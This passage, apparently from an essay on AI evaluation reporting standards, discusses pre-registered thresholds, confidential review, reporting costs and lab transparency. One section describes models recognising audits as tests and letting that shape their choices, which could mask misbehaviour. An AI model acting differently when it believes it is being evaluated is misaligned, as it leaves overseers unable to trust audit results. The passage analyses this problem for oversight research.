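The update shows that the lab shouldn't have ruled out the danger in March, because its own score of 3 would have been too high with a buffer of 6. The failure also affects models that the outside tester never examined. If the lab had cleared a smaller model with a score of 2, the new buffer would raise that score to 8, and the lab would have to reopen that verdict too.

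The record also makes it harder for the lab to change its standard without readers noticing. After the outside test, the lab might argue that a novice would need help with 10 tasks, so a model able to do 9 was still below the threshold. The lab might be right, but readers could see that it had used a threshold of 8 until a model exceeded it, and they could ask for evidence for the new number.

The new claim covers only the 20 tasks, because the experts might be wrong about how many of them matter, or the tasks might omit the hardest part of the work.

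### Dangerous details

Some information about dangerous capability tests could help an attacker. Anthropic gives this as one reason for showing material to outside evaluators instead of publishing it. Another is commercial sensitivity, for instance about training and computing power. Commercial sensitivity is a weaker reason for withholding evidence about a public danger. If details would be dangerous to publish, STREAM allows a developer to omit them, give them to an independent body, and include that body's statement in the report.

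Most of the invented record would be safe to publish. Learning that a model solved 3 tasks, or that 5 would have worried the lab, would not help anyone make a pathogen. The entries on defeaters and elicitation are riskier because attackers could learn from them which planning program to use. The lab could give the program's name to a government safety institute and tell the public only that a planning tool accounted for most of the additional tasks solved.

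Vishwarupe and colleagues note that few people are qualified to do confidential review and that some of them have ties to the labs. They would log every access to the material and exclude reviewers who had worked with a paper's authors in the previous five years. The exclusion would make the review more independent but leave even fewer people to do it.

### Does more reporting cost too much?

The writing itself takes little work. *Frontier Lag* estimates that stating the model version, how the tested system compares with the best available, and whether it used a reasoning mode would add about two sentences to the methods section of a typical academic paper. McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page template for STREAM. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, most authors could tell within minutes that the claim inventory didn't apply to them, and the others might need several hours.

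Confidential review takes more work. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate 40 to 60 hours of reviewers' time per paper, or 200 to 300 hours for a trial with five papers. That is little work for a company releasing a major model, but it could be a lot for a review body with a few experts and many models to examine.

Labs may find the loss of freedom harder to accept than the hours of work. A company that writes down in advance that a score of 5 would change its verdict has less room to explain away a score of 6. If it discovers after testing that the number was badly chosen, it can still change the number in the record, but it will have to explain why in public, when people have reason to be suspicious.

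### Complete forms and wrong conclusions

A standard can also lead labs to complete every item without telling readers much. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used an automated system to score the documentation of 50 models for completeness, at a total cost of less than $3. Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft scored about 80%, while most developers scored below 60%.

By contrast, Anthropic's best-reported test for Claude Opus 4 at least partly met only 11 of 23 STREAM criteria (48%). The two figures aren't directly comparable, because they cover different Claude models and Mamirov and colleagues looked at documentation in general. But they show how much a lab's apparent openness depends on what reviewers check. xAI was in the 80% group even though it published no account of what changed in any of the four revisions of its safety framework that Zhu studied.

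One of the invented claims in the NeurIPS proposal is complete, with a sample, a percentage and a confidence interval, but it accidentally uses "reduces" for an increase in the model's refusal rate from 71% to 94%. An automated check for missing fields would pass this claim, though someone reading for sense should notice the mistake.

A lab can report how often a model treats a situation as a test and still omit the effect on the model's behaviour, which readers most need to know. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reported that in 43% of transcripts from its automated behavioural audit, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But according to cheema, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this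 awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

Suppose the model acts on awareness of being tested in 43% of the transcripts and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 2% of the rest. The audit will find misbehaviour in about 1.1% of all transcripts. If awareness prevents misbehaviour, the rate in real use could be 2%. If awareness makes no difference, 1.1% is a fair estimate. A lab could help readers judge which is more likely by publishing separate rates for the two groups. The comparison would still be imperfect, because the scenarios a model recognises as tests may also differ in other ways.

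A lab can also document a claim well and still be wrong. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR assessed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automating AI research with Claude Opus 4.6. After taking account of corrections it expected Anthropic to make, METR had no issues with how the company presented the available evidence. But it thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. A list of assumptions might have made this omission easier to notice, but only if Anthropic had realised it was making the assumption.

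No reporting standard lets readers detect a lab that lies. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. A lab could similarly fill in a STREAM template with false numbers. Detecting this takes an audit with access to the lab's own records. A legal ban on misleading statements gives labs a further reason to be honest.

Cotra thinks the emphasis on verifying safety claims is premature, because companies don't yet publish enough evidence about whether people could lose control of AI. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish enough evidence for other scientists to form their own views. A one-page record wouldn't be enough, because someone who doubted that the model in the invented example had really tried would need transcripts of its attempts. Even METR, which treated this kind of openness as its main goal when it investigated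 the Hugging Face incident, published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code.
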